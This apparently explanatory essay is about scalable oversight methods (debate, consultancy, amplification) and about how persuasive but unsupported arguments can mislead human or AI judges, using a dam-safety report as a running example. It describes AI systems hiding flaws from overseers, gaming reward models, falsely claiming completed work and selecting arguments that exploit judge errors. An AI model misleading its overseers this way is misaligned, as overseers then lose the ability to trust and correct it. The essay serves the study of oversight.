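# Persuasive Arguments That an Overseer Should Not Accept

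## How overseers use arguments to judge AI systems

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work is too long or too difficult for its supervisor to check directly. In several proposed solutions, a stronger system explains why its answer is right or attacks another system's answer, and a judge, which may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides which to accept. Developers can use the judge's decisions to train the stronger system. These methods fail when a persuasive argument misleads the judge into accepting a conclusion that the argument does not adequately support. This is a compelling-argument failure, and training that rewards a system for convincing its judge can make it more likely.

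### Work that nobody can check directly

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether a person can do them or judge the result. A person can label a photograph, so a system can learn by imitating the labels. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip joint by joint, but anyone watching can tell whether it did one. In a third kind of task, a person can neither do the work nor tell, on seeing it, whether it is right. For example, an ordinary player of the board game Go can tell almost nothing about the quality of a move by looking at it when the move was picked by a program much stronger than any human.

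Suppose an AI system has written a 300-page technical report concluding that an old dam can safely hold two metres more water than it does now. A public official who trained as an engineer but has never worked on dams has one working day to decide whether the report is correct. The report contains about 2,000 measurements, calculations and inferences, and one of them is wrong. On page 212, the system took the strength of the clay under the dam from dry samples, although the clay there is wet and much weaker. With the correct figure, the report would not support its conclusion.

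The official could check steps at random. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) calculates the odds for a similar case, a conference schedule that has to meet J requirements. If the schedule breaks at least one of them, checking one requirement at random will find a fault with probability at least 1/J. If one of 2,000 steps is bad, an official who has time to check 40 in a day has a 2 per cent chance of picking it, and she must still recognise that it is bad.

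She could also ask the system to explain itself. Unlike random checks, an explanation can direct her to the steps the conclusion depends on. But a plausible explanation may not describe how the system actually reached its answer, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The content of the explanation helps her only to the extent that it contains claims she can test.

### From judgements to training

The official's verdict affects more than one dam if developers train on it. In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times, receives a number called the reward for each attempt, and changes to earn higher rewards. The program being trained is called the policy. Here it is a language model, whose internal parameters determine what it is likely to write in reply to a prompt.

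The rules of a board game determine the reward, and a short script can check answers to a mathematics problem with a known solution. Many of the tasks people want language models to do can't be checked this way, so the reward has to come from someone's opinion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as examples.

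Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to turn opinions into rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that outputs a score estimating how much people would like a response. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. Developers use a reward model because people cannot rate responses as fast as training produces them.

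Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with an AI model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use a simple version in which a smaller model judges each solution to a mathematics problem eight times. The reward is the share of favourable votes, so six votes out of eight earn 0.75. The researchers chose a weak judge on purpose, because they think developers will naturally use one generation of models to judge the next, which will often be better at the task than its judge.

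The judge's mistakes enter the training. If judges approve a thousand reports and reject a thousand others, training moves the AI system towards whatever the approved reports had in common, which may not be correctness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies AI risks, treats this as a research problem in its own right. *Cognitive Science*, part of AISI's research agenda, gives the example of judges who must reward computer code although they cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. It also lists reasons why human judges introduce error into training, including limited attention and cognitive biases. Researchers in scalable oversight try to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. Debate and amplification are two such methods, and researchers compare them with consultancy, a simpler arrangement that does not attempt this reduction.

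### Consultancy

In consultancy, a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer to a judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the protocol. Judges saw a question about a short story with one correct and one incorrect answer, but only the consultant could read the story. The consultant was a person in some sessions and GPT-4 in others. Each consultant defended a randomly assigned answer, so about half argued for the incorrect one. Consultants could support their case with short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge and consultant took turns, and the judge could ask questions and chose when to stop.

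In the dam example, the consultant might be randomly assigned to argue that the report is correct. It shows the official the flood forecasts and the concrete tests, all of them sound, with page references. It does not mention page 212. If she asks about the ground beneath the dam, it can quote the figure for the clay and leave out where the samples came from. The official has to decide whether the claim is true after hearing only the case for it, and if she does not think of the question that could undermine that case, nobody will suggest it to her.

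Michael and colleagues had the system defend a falsehood half of the time to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model might mislead its raters without being told to. Elasky and colleagues use a milder form, open consultancy, in which the system works out its own answer and then defends it. Zhang and colleagues observe that everyday chatbot use has much the same structure, since one person questions one model and decides whether to accept its answer.

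### Debate

Debate adds an opponent, and Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described it as a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see the question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and training rewards each side for winning. A single model can play both sides, as Go programs do when they improve by playing against themselves.

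Suppose one system, Alice, says that the report on the dam is correct. The other, Bob, says it is wrong because the figure for the clay on page 212 comes from dry samples. Alice replies that page 230 corrects for moisture. Bob then quotes the sentence on page 230, which applies the correction to a layer of sand, not to the clay. The official can now check whether the correction covers the clay by reading that one sentence.

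The two systems' debate covered only a small part of the case for and against the report. The complete case would be a huge tree of points, objections and replies, and the debate followed a single path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that a path chosen by strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree. They compare this to Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves can still see who wins when two professionals finish a game. The argument holds only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they present as a claim to test by experiment.

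A judge in a debate therefore has to decide the last contested point correctly, but she does not have to find the flaw herself. She also has to wait for that point. After Alice mentioned page 230, the report looked sound again, and an official who stopped there would have approved it. Irving and colleagues suggest a sample instruction to the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." They also want judges to reward a system that admits a question is too hard to settle, if it can defend that admission against its opponent.

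The scoring that Michael and colleagues used makes the difference between the roles exact. The judge finished with a probability p for the correct answer and scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where t is the number of times that the judge had chosen to continue. Leaving the continuation penalty aside, a judge who ended at 50 per cent scored −1 and one who ended at 90 per cent about −0.15. Each debater scored log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's own answer, whether or not it was true. So the judge did well by being right, and the debaters did well when the judge believed them.

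Michael and colleagues assigned the debaters their sides. In the original proposal, both systems may pick the same answer, and neither has to defend a position it would not have chosen. Once training is over, users can also take the system's opening answer without a debate.

### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification, a method that does not use an opponent. Amplification combines many calls to a limited, trusted agent to answer or evaluate more than the agent could alone. In the paper's notation, H is a human expert, X is the AI system in training, and Amplify^H(X) is the expert working with several copies of X.

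One round of training begins with a question Q. The expert asks a subquestion, Q₁, and a copy of X gives an answer, A₁. After k subquestions, the expert uses the answers to compose an answer A to Q. X then trains to produce A directly from Q. The next round uses the improved X, so the expert's team is stronger and gives X better answers to imitate.

X's first answers are random. But the expert can answer some simple questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can answer simple questions, the expert can answer questions one level harder by splitting them into simple ones, and X learns these answers too. Because experts' time is scarce, another model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training examples. Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five small algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program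 in place of the human. Their experiments therefore provide evidence about whether such training is stable, but not about whether people can split up real questions well.

The method suits long documents. In one of the paper's examples, the expert is asked what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document, and can split up the question without reading it all. For the dam, the official might ask whether the flood forecasts are right, whether the ground is strong enough, and whether the conclusion follows if both answers are yes. The second question leads to narrower ones, and eventually to which samples produced the figure on page 212 and whether they were wet. *Iterated Amplification and Debate*, a set of slides from the Future of Life Institute, breaks down the security of a large computer network in this way, as far as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

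Nobody in this arrangement has to understand the whole report. The official has to choose subquestions that together cover what could be wrong, combine the answers sensibly, and rely on answers she has not checked. In a debate, whoever answers a subquestion is trying to win the larger argument. Amplification removes that motive for misleading her, because a separate copy of X answers each subquestion and has no side to defend, but the copy can still give a wrong answer with a convincing reason.

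Debate and amplification both remain in use as research ideas. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy for people judging claims about COVID-19. Kenton and colleagues trained models through debate in 2026 and still list amplification among the approaches to scalable oversight.

### When approval becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed this in a 1975 article on monetary policy. Christiano and colleagues give an example from machine learning. Users' reported satisfaction may be a fair guide to whether a system does them good, but a system trained to maximise it may end up keeping up false appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings.

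A judge's approval is a measure of this kind, and correctness is the goal it should track. The two usually go together when an official reads reports by human engineers, because engineers who write clearly and cite their sources tend also to have done the sums properly. Training can weaken this connection because it tries many ways of writing a report and keeps those that win approval. This favours sound steps where the official can tell them from unsound ones. She cannot do so on page 212, where a reassuring sentence about the clay wins as much approval as a correct figure and may be easier to produce. Michael and colleagues similarly conclude that if raters in RLHF cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training teaches models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

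Debate and amplification are meant to make an overseer's approval a better measure of an AI system's work. In debate, an opponent has a reason to point out details the overseer might miss, while in amplification somebody asks about them separately. In both, someone still has to read an argument and decide whether to believe it, and the most convincing argument a system can find may not be a good one. Irving and colleagues worry that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous and rather like training it to deceive. They add that single systems trained without debate can already learn to fool whatever computes their reward, so dropping debate would not remove the danger.

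## What makes accepting an argument a failure, and how it differs from ordinary error

The official in the dam example would be wrong to approve the report, but "wrong" could mean three things. The dam may be unsafe at the higher water level. The report may fail to show that the dam is safe, whether or not it is. Or the official's way of deciding may often go wrong with reports from this source. These are three standards for when a judge should not accept an argument, and they can lead to different verdicts.

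### Truth, support and method

By the truth standard, accepting an argument is a failure if its conclusion is false. An overseer ultimately cares about this, because a weak dam can flood the valley even if the argument for its safety was good. This standard is also the easiest to use in an experiment. Michael and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could count how often judges picked the wrong one. But a judge can't apply this standard while deciding, because she wouldn't need the argument if she already knew whether the conclusion was true. The standard also gives her credit for lucky guesses.

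Under the support standard, accepting an argument is a failure if its reasons do not make the conclusion likely enough for the decision at hand. A 95 per cent likelihood may be enough for choosing a meeting date, but it is far too low for storing more water above a town. The official can, at least in principle, apply this standard by reading the argument.

Researchers can test whether a judge notices bad support without asking whether the conclusion is true. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes a test of this kind for AI judges, called fallacy oversight, which measures how often a judge fails to react to a flaw in a response. A judge that keeps its verdict may have missed the flaw, or it may have reacted to the flaw and landed on the old verdict by chance. The test corrects for this with the formula

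b = (RR + CR − 1) / (2CR − 1),

where b is the share of flaws that the judge really misses, RR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the flaw appears, and CR is how often the judge repeats its verdict when nothing has changed. If a judge repeats itself 95 per cent of the time and keeps its verdict on 14 per cent of the flawed responses, it really misses 10 per cent of the flaws.

By the method standard, accepting an argument is a failure if the judge's way of deciding is unreliable for arguments produced the way this one was. An official who is right about 99 per cent of human engineers' reports may do badly with those of a system trained on her approval. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, describes the issue using an error bound, under which a person answers wrongly on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ. The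 bound means little until someone specifies μ. People may rarely err on the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may lead them to strange questions that fall mostly inside the small fraction they get wrong.

Under the method standard alone, too many cases count as failures. An official who approves every report longer than 200 pages is using a bad method, but if she approves a long report that is entirely sound, no argument has misled her.

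A compelling-argument failure combines the support and method standards. The judge accepts a conclusion because of an argument that, considered together with how it reached her, does not support the conclusion well enough. The argument misleads her by being persuasive, and someone or something selected it for its effect on her.

An ordinary error does not come from this kind of selection. If a tired engineer misreads the sample labels and writes on page 212 that the clay is strong, the official who believes him makes an ordinary error. If a model writes the same sentence because similar sentences won approval during training, believing it is a compelling-argument failure. This failure need not involve any intention to deceive or any carelessness by the official, who may have had no way to find out where the sentence came from.

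### Four test cases

An overseer can also reach a true conclusion through a bad argument. Suppose the dam is safe after all, because an old drainage layer that the report never mentions keeps the water pressure low. The official approves the report because of the figure from the dry samples. Her decision meets the truth standard but not the support standard. If training selected the passage about the clay for its effect on her, this is a compelling-argument failure, because the passage would have persuaded her just as well without the drainage layer. Her approval rewards the passage in training, and the next dam may have no drainage layer. An experiment that only counts correct verdicts will miss this failure, because it counts a debater who wins with a bad argument for the right answer as a success.

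Honest evidence can mislead by chance. Suppose engineers drill six holes at random places in a clay layer, and all six samples test as strong. If a sample tests as strong 90 per cent of the time when the layer is sound and 30 per cent of the time when it is weak, six strong samples are (0.9/0.3)⁶ = 729 times as likely from a sound layer as from a weak one. An official who began with even odds should now be more than 99.8 per cent confident that the layer is sound. But a weak layer will produce this result about 7 times in 10,000. If that is what happened, she made an ordinary error, because she failed the truth standard but met the support and method standards.

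Now suppose that an AI system has sixty samples and shows her six strong ones whenever it can find that many. Even a weak layer would yield six strong samples more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so seeing them should leave her very close to even odds. The six laboratory sheets could be identical in both cases, and entirely accurate, so an official who reads only the sheets cannot tell how much they support the conclusion.

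*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" of this sort, hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer makes only true statements, such as that the box has a blue stamp and that blue stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds, but he chooses which ones to make. In *The Bottom Line*, the preceding essay, the arguer's written conclusion is evidence only of which box's owner paid him more, whereas an honest inquirer's conclusion is evidence about the boxes because it depends on what they look like.

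*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* also uses a game show in which one of three doors hides money. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens another door with an empty room behind it, she should switch to door 3. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when the contestant's first choice was right, she should stay. She sees the same empty room in all three cases, but what she should conclude depends on the host's rule.

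*Filtered evidence*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, notes that selected evidence can still be useful to someone who considers it carefully. For example, if the system had sixty samples and every reason to show six strong ones, but could show only two, the official would have learned a good deal about the clay.

A valid argument, one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, can still fail the support standard when the judge cannot check a premise. The report might argue that the dam will hold if the clay is stronger than a certain figure, and that the clay is in fact stronger, so the dam will hold. The official can see that the reasoning is valid, but she can't test the clay. If she is 70 per cent confident about the clay and certain of the other premise, the argument justifies no more than 70 per cent confidence in the conclusion. Small doubts also add up in long arguments.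 If an argument needs twenty independent premises and each is 99 per cent likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 82 per cent.

Whether accepting the argument would be a compelling-argument failure depends on why the overseer believes the premise. If she relies on a certificate from a laboratory whose results have usually held up, and the laboratory made a mistake this time, she makes an ordinary error. Nobody can avoid all such errors, because everybody relies on facts they have not checked. It is a compelling-argument failure if training favoured arguments that put their weakest claim where she could not test it, and the valid reasoning around that claim misled her into thinking it was established.

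An argument can change what the judge wants without changing her beliefs about the engineering. Suppose the report describes at length how cheap electricity from a fuller reservoir would help poor families in the valley, and the official comes to think that a risk she would have refused yesterday is worth taking. She approves the report, though her beliefs about the clay have not changed. By the truth standard, this is not a failure, since she holds no new false belief. But if developers treat her approval as a verdict that the report's engineering is correct, her acceptance is a failure, because the families' needs have no bearing on the strength of the clay.

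The case is harder if her task was to decide whether to raise the water. The effect on poor families may be a good reason she had overlooked, and people sometimes change their goals for good reasons. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the papers that proposed debate and amplification, has suggested that a judge evaluated an argument badly if, once she fully understood how she came to be persuaded, she would not think she should have been. This test works well for page 212, since an official who learned about the dry samples would withdraw her approval. It works less well for a change of goals. The person looking back now has the new goals and may endorse the process because of them.

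The method standard helps a little here. If training could have rewarded the system for moving her to the opposite goal, and the system could have done so just as easily, her new goal is poor evidence about which goal is better. The definition is still least exact in this case, because people often don't agree on how to measure how well a reason supports a goal.

### Sycophancy, false statements and adversarial examples

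Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they already believe or want to hear, and it doesn't require an argument. If the official hopes the dam will pass, a sycophantic system may just tell her that it does. A compelling argument can persuade her against her own beliefs and hopes, for instance when she firmly believes the dam is unsafe. The two overlap when a system builds its argument around her hopes. Such an argument would exploit confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues describe this bias as a challenge for scalable oversight because evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

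Plain false statements differ from persuasive but flawed arguments. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists compelling but false mathematical proofs among the errors in research that current AI models produce. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of samples. An overseer can expose such a claim by running the code, without assessing the model's reasoning. With a false proof, she has the whole argument in front of her but still has to find the line that does not follow. A false statement can also be a premise in an argument, so one report may contain both problems.

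An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. An image classifier may label a photograph of a bus as an ostrich after its pixels are changed too slightly for a person to notice. This kind of attack resembles training against a judge, since both involve searching for inputs that get the wrong score. But the altered pixels give nobody a reason to think the bus is an ostrich, and anyone who looks at the picture can see the mistake. A judge who has accepted a compelling argument, by contrast, can repeat its reasons to a colleague, who may accept them too.

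Christiano draws a related contrast between an argument and a magic phrase, a string of words that makes an agent fail whenever it reads it. An overseer might protect the agent by handling words more carefully, for instance by never showing it a whole sentence. This is harder to do with an argument, because someone eventually has to evaluate it. The boundary is less clear with AI judges. A meaningless string that raises a model's score for an answer is an adversarial example, and a misleading proof is a compelling argument, but some text could work in both ways.

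### Random errors and shared errors

Ordinary errors can be random or systematic. A judge who misreads a figure because she is tired makes a random error, and will probably read the figure correctly tomorrow. A systematic error recurs whenever the judge meets the same kind of input. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a possible example. Its three best judges made about 60 to 65 per cent of their mistakes by accepting wrong solutions, and the rest by rejecting correct ones. The study links this to a "default accept" bias that earlier work had reported. The share alone does not prove a bias, because it also depends on how many of the solutions were wrong. But a judge that leans towards acceptance will keep making the same mistake, even if nobody has chosen the solutions to persuade it.

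Christiano uses this difference to separate two problems in amplification. He imagines many copies of himself working together on a hard question. Once in a million days, one copy might feel an irresistible urge to destroy the world. The others are very unlikely to feel it on the same day, so they can outvote or correct him. But if a clever argument convinces one copy to sabotage the work, showing the argument to ten copies would convince all ten.

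Suppose that 11 officials judge every report, and the majority decides. Each of them wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad arguments. If their errors are independent, so that every bad argument has a 1 per cent chance of persuading each official separately, the majority errs only when at least six of them err together. The probability that exactly six do is

462 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where 462 is the number of ways to choose six officials out of eleven. The cases with seven or more add less than 1 per cent to this figure. The majority therefore accepts about one bad argument in 2.3 billion.

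Now suppose that the errors are shared. One bad argument in a hundred persuades all 11 officials, and the other 99 persuade none of them. Each official still accepts 1 per cent of bad arguments, but so does the majority, so the ten extra officials do not reduce the error rate. A test that shows many different bad arguments to a single official would give the same result in both situations. Telling them apart requires showing the same arguments to several officials and checking whether they accept the same ones.

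Even when shared errors are rare, they can account for nearly all of the majority's errors. If one bad argument in a thousand persuades everybody and the rest of each official's errors are independent, the majority accepts about 0.1 per cent of bad arguments. That is only a tenth of a single official's error rate, although nine-tenths of her errors are independent of her colleagues', and it is more than two million times the majority's error rate under full independence. Voting can also make a bad argument more likely to be accepted. If an argument has a 60 per cent chance of persuading each official independently, it has a 75 per cent chance of persuading the majority.

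The hope that a majority will judge better than its members goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, whose jury theorem assumes that jurors vote independently and are each right more often than not. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, say that the field's optimistic results hold in suitable circumstances. Putting the 11 officials in separate rooms would not make their errors independent, because they would still read the same report. If they all saw the six misleading samples from random holes, they could all reason well and still reach the same false conclusion, so a shared error is not always a compelling-argument failure. Panels of AI judges fall between full independence and complete dependence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and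 Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts nine judges at about two.

Reliability amplification reduces the independent part of the errors by combining agents that fail rarely and independently into a group that fails more rarely. In Christiano's version, three copies of an agent discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote. If each copy goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, two of the three go wrong together about 0.03 per cent of the time. He adds that the copies must have roughly equal abilities. Otherwise, a far cleverer copy that had gone wrong might persuade the others during the discussion, and they would then share its error.

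Security amplification deals with inputs that would mislead every copy. It combines agents so that inputs that mislead the group are harder to find than inputs that mislead any one agent. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the agent behave badly, rather than by the share of random inputs that do so, because a search does not pick inputs at random. If one report in ten billion would fool all 11 officials, they are safe with the reports that human engineers happen to write, but they may not be safe with reports from a system trained to produce whatever they approve. The 1 per cent in the jury example also describes only one collection of bad arguments, and selecting arguments for persuasiveness can raise it.

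Repeating a question therefore corrects different mistakes than changing it does. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains that an overseer can average out random noise in people's answers by sampling enough of them, but if people are systematically wrong about a question, the procedure needs different questions. The eight votes that Kenton and colleagues took from one model can average out its random variation but not correct its systematic mistakes. For the dam, asking ten more officials whether page 212 is convincing may produce ten more approvals, while asking one of them whether the samples were wet or dry could reveal the error. Security amplification would have to find such questions without knowing in advance where the error was, and Christiano proposes splitting the evaluation into parts small enough that no single judge takes in the whole argument.

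## How selecting arguments for persuasiveness produces bad ones

An official who wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad arguments may still be a good judge of a single report. But suppose that the dam is unsafe, and an AI system writes 200 arguments that it is safe. Before showing her anything, the system tests them all on a reward model that predicts her verdicts accurately. If each argument independently has a 1 per cent chance of persuading her, the chance that at least one of them would is

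1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If each bad argument independently has a 1 per cent chance of persuading an official, a system must generate 69 of them for an even chance that at least one would persuade her, and 459 for a 99 per cent chance. She judges as carefully as before, but the system now shows her only an argument that it predicts she will accept.

The chance that at least one of the 200 arguments persuades a majority would fall to about one in 11 million with a panel of 11 officials whose errors were independent, but it stays at 87 per cent if the officials all make the same errors. The calculation also assumes that the arguments succeed or fail independently. Two hundred rewordings of one bad argument may all fail together, while a system that learns from near misses may need far fewer than 200 attempts.

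The simplest search of this kind is best-of-N selection. A model generates N responses to one prompt, a judge or reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring response. Reinforcement learning applies similar pressure more gradually.

Such a search makes the official's approval weaker evidence that a claim is true. Suppose she accepts 60 per cent of arguments for true claims and 1 per cent of arguments for false ones. If she starts with even odds and accepts the only argument anyone wrote, she should be 98 per cent confident in the claim. A search through 200 arguments is almost certain to find one she accepts if the claim is true, but it will also find one 87 per cent of the time if the claim is false. After accepting an argument found this way, she should be only about 54 per cent confident.

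Searching through fewer answers does less harm. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compares an imperfect judge with one who never accepts a wrong answer but is otherwise the same. In a search through N answers, the imperfect judge's success rate is lower by at most N times her rate of false acceptances. If that rate is 1 per cent, her success rate is at most five percentage points lower in a search through five answers. For 200 answers the limit is 200 points, which is uninformative because success rates cannot differ by more than 100 points.

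For larger searches, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for how many times a judge should read each argument before deciding by majority vote. If the judge has at most a one-in-three chance of accepting any particular bad argument on each fresh, independent reading, 179 readings per argument would keep the chance of any false acceptance among 200 arguments below 1 per cent. This bound does not cover a compelling bad argument, because the judge accepts it on most readings.

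*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how a judge's errors affect the accuracy of the answers it selects. A small language model attempted each of 512 school mathematics questions 32 times. A single attempt was right 21 per cent of the time, while a perfect judge choosing among the attempts got 77 per cent of the questions right. That figure fell to 53 per cent when 10 per cent of the judge's verdicts were reversed, and to 29 per cent when 30 per cent were reversed.

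A 10 per cent error rate can do this much damage because wrong attempts outnumber right ones on hard questions. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, τ the share of right attempts that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Then the share of accepted attempts that are right is

pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f).

If 2 attempts out of 32 are right, and the checker accepts 90 per cent of right attempts (τ = 0.9) and 10 per cent of wrong ones (f = 0.1), then 37.5 per cent of the attempts it accepts are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics solutions that an automatic checker had accepted and human experts then rechecked. Of the accepted solutions, 28 per cent were wrong on problems where the model needed two attempts to get one accepted, 35 per cent where it needed three or four, and 49 per cent where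 it needed five to eight.

### Real support and the judge's error

Judges often give scores instead of simply accepting or rejecting. Write the judge's score for an argument as

U = V + E,

where V is the argument's real support for its conclusion and E is the judge's error. The judge sees only U. An argument can score highly because its support is strong, because the judge overrates it, or through some of both, so choosing the highest U favours high values of E as well as high values of V.

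Suppose that V and E are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the best of 10 arguments will score about 2.2 and the best of 200 about 3.9. Half of each score is error, so the best of 200 has more support than the best of 10 (1.9 instead of 1.1), but the judge also overrates it by more (1.9 instead of 1.1). If her errors had a standard deviation of 3, the best of 200 would score about 8.7 on average, and only 0.9 of that would be support.

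*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because the judge can correct for it with Bayes' theorem. If she knows that half of a high score is usually error, she can halve the score. This correction doesn't change which argument wins, but it stops her from believing the winner too strongly.

The harm from a longer search depends on the tail of E, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1 per cent of the errors that reach four standard deviations also reach five, so a very high score usually combines a fairly large error with fairly good support. Extreme errors are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution. For example, if the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x², 64 per cent of the errors above 4 are also above 5. A very high score then most likely comes from one enormous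 error.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 essay by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, gives two results for independent V and E. If E has a heavy tail and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average V of arguments above a threshold falls back to the average for all arguments as the threshold rises, so extreme selection gives arguments no better on average than random ones. If E's tail is lighter than exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

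A rare but large error can make a longer search select a worse argument, even without a heavy tail. Suppose that V is normal as before, and that one argument in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 points to its score, while the official judges all the others perfectly. The highest-scoring of 10 arguments has an average support of about 1.5, and the highest-scoring of 200 has 2.3. With 1,000 arguments the average drops to 1.4, because there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one contains the trick, and an argument with the trick wins however weak it is. With a million, the average would rise to about 3.2, because the search would select the best-supported of roughly a thousand arguments with the trick.

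Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find a similar reversal when right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more widely spread. If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

N = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(σ₂ − σ₁)²),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for right answers, and μ₂ and σ₂ those for wrong ones. With means of 3 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the formula gives N ≈ 90. It is only a first approximation, and if half of the answers are right, a direct calculation puts the crossover nearer 1,000.

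Nobody knows whether human judges' errors have light or heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested two openly available reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. Yet earlier experiments found that optimising too hard against a reward model lowers real quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the quality of the response, which would violate the assumption of independence behind the reassuring result.

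In one of Thomas and Kwa's examples, a judge scores very good and very bad arguments perfectly and makes errors only on middling ones. Even if these errors average zero and have a light tail, they can vary enough that nearly all of the highest scores go to middling arguments. A related objection, in a comment published with the 2023 essay, is that a superhumanly clever attempt to manipulate an expert would not act like independent random noise. Thomas and Kwa also expect more complicated plans to vary more in quality and to be harder to rate. The model U = V + E explains why selection favours errors, but its predictions about very strong selection depend on assumptions that real arguments probably violate.

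### Four ways the score stops tracking support

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial versions of the law, which often occur together. The model above is an example of the regressional version, where selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. If the official scores 200 reports of similar quality, she probably overrated the one with the highest score, perhaps because its diagrams suited her taste.

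In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among human engineers, reports with 60 references may be more careful than reports with 10. A system trained on the official's approval might write a report with 3,000 references, which is far outside her experience and in a range where the number of references has nothing to do with care. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the system's behaviour changes sharply as selection becomes stronger.

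Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure directly and so breaks its connection to the goal. Suppose sound reports usually include a section of cross-checks, because careful engineers check their sums and record the checks. If developers tell the system to add such a section to every report, the official will see more cross-checks, but the sums may be no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no more useful.

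The adversarial version involves another agent with its own goals. A system that wanted the reservoir filled for its own reasons could study how the official reads and put the false figure on page 212 because she rarely gets past page 200. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where an incentive creates the conflict. Their example is the story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Rewarding a system for the official's approval is an incentive of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that adversarial effects were unlikely in its experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and cautions that its results might not hold for models capable of them.

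### Selection without intent

A system can mislead its overseer without trying to. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, made this point in an online discussion of Christiano's proposals for training AI systems. One hope was that an overseer who could see a system's thoughts would notice it planning to attack her judgement. Dai objected that the system might be following a line of thought about something else, which happened to trigger a flaw in her evaluation. Training would reinforce that line of thought because it earned a high reward.

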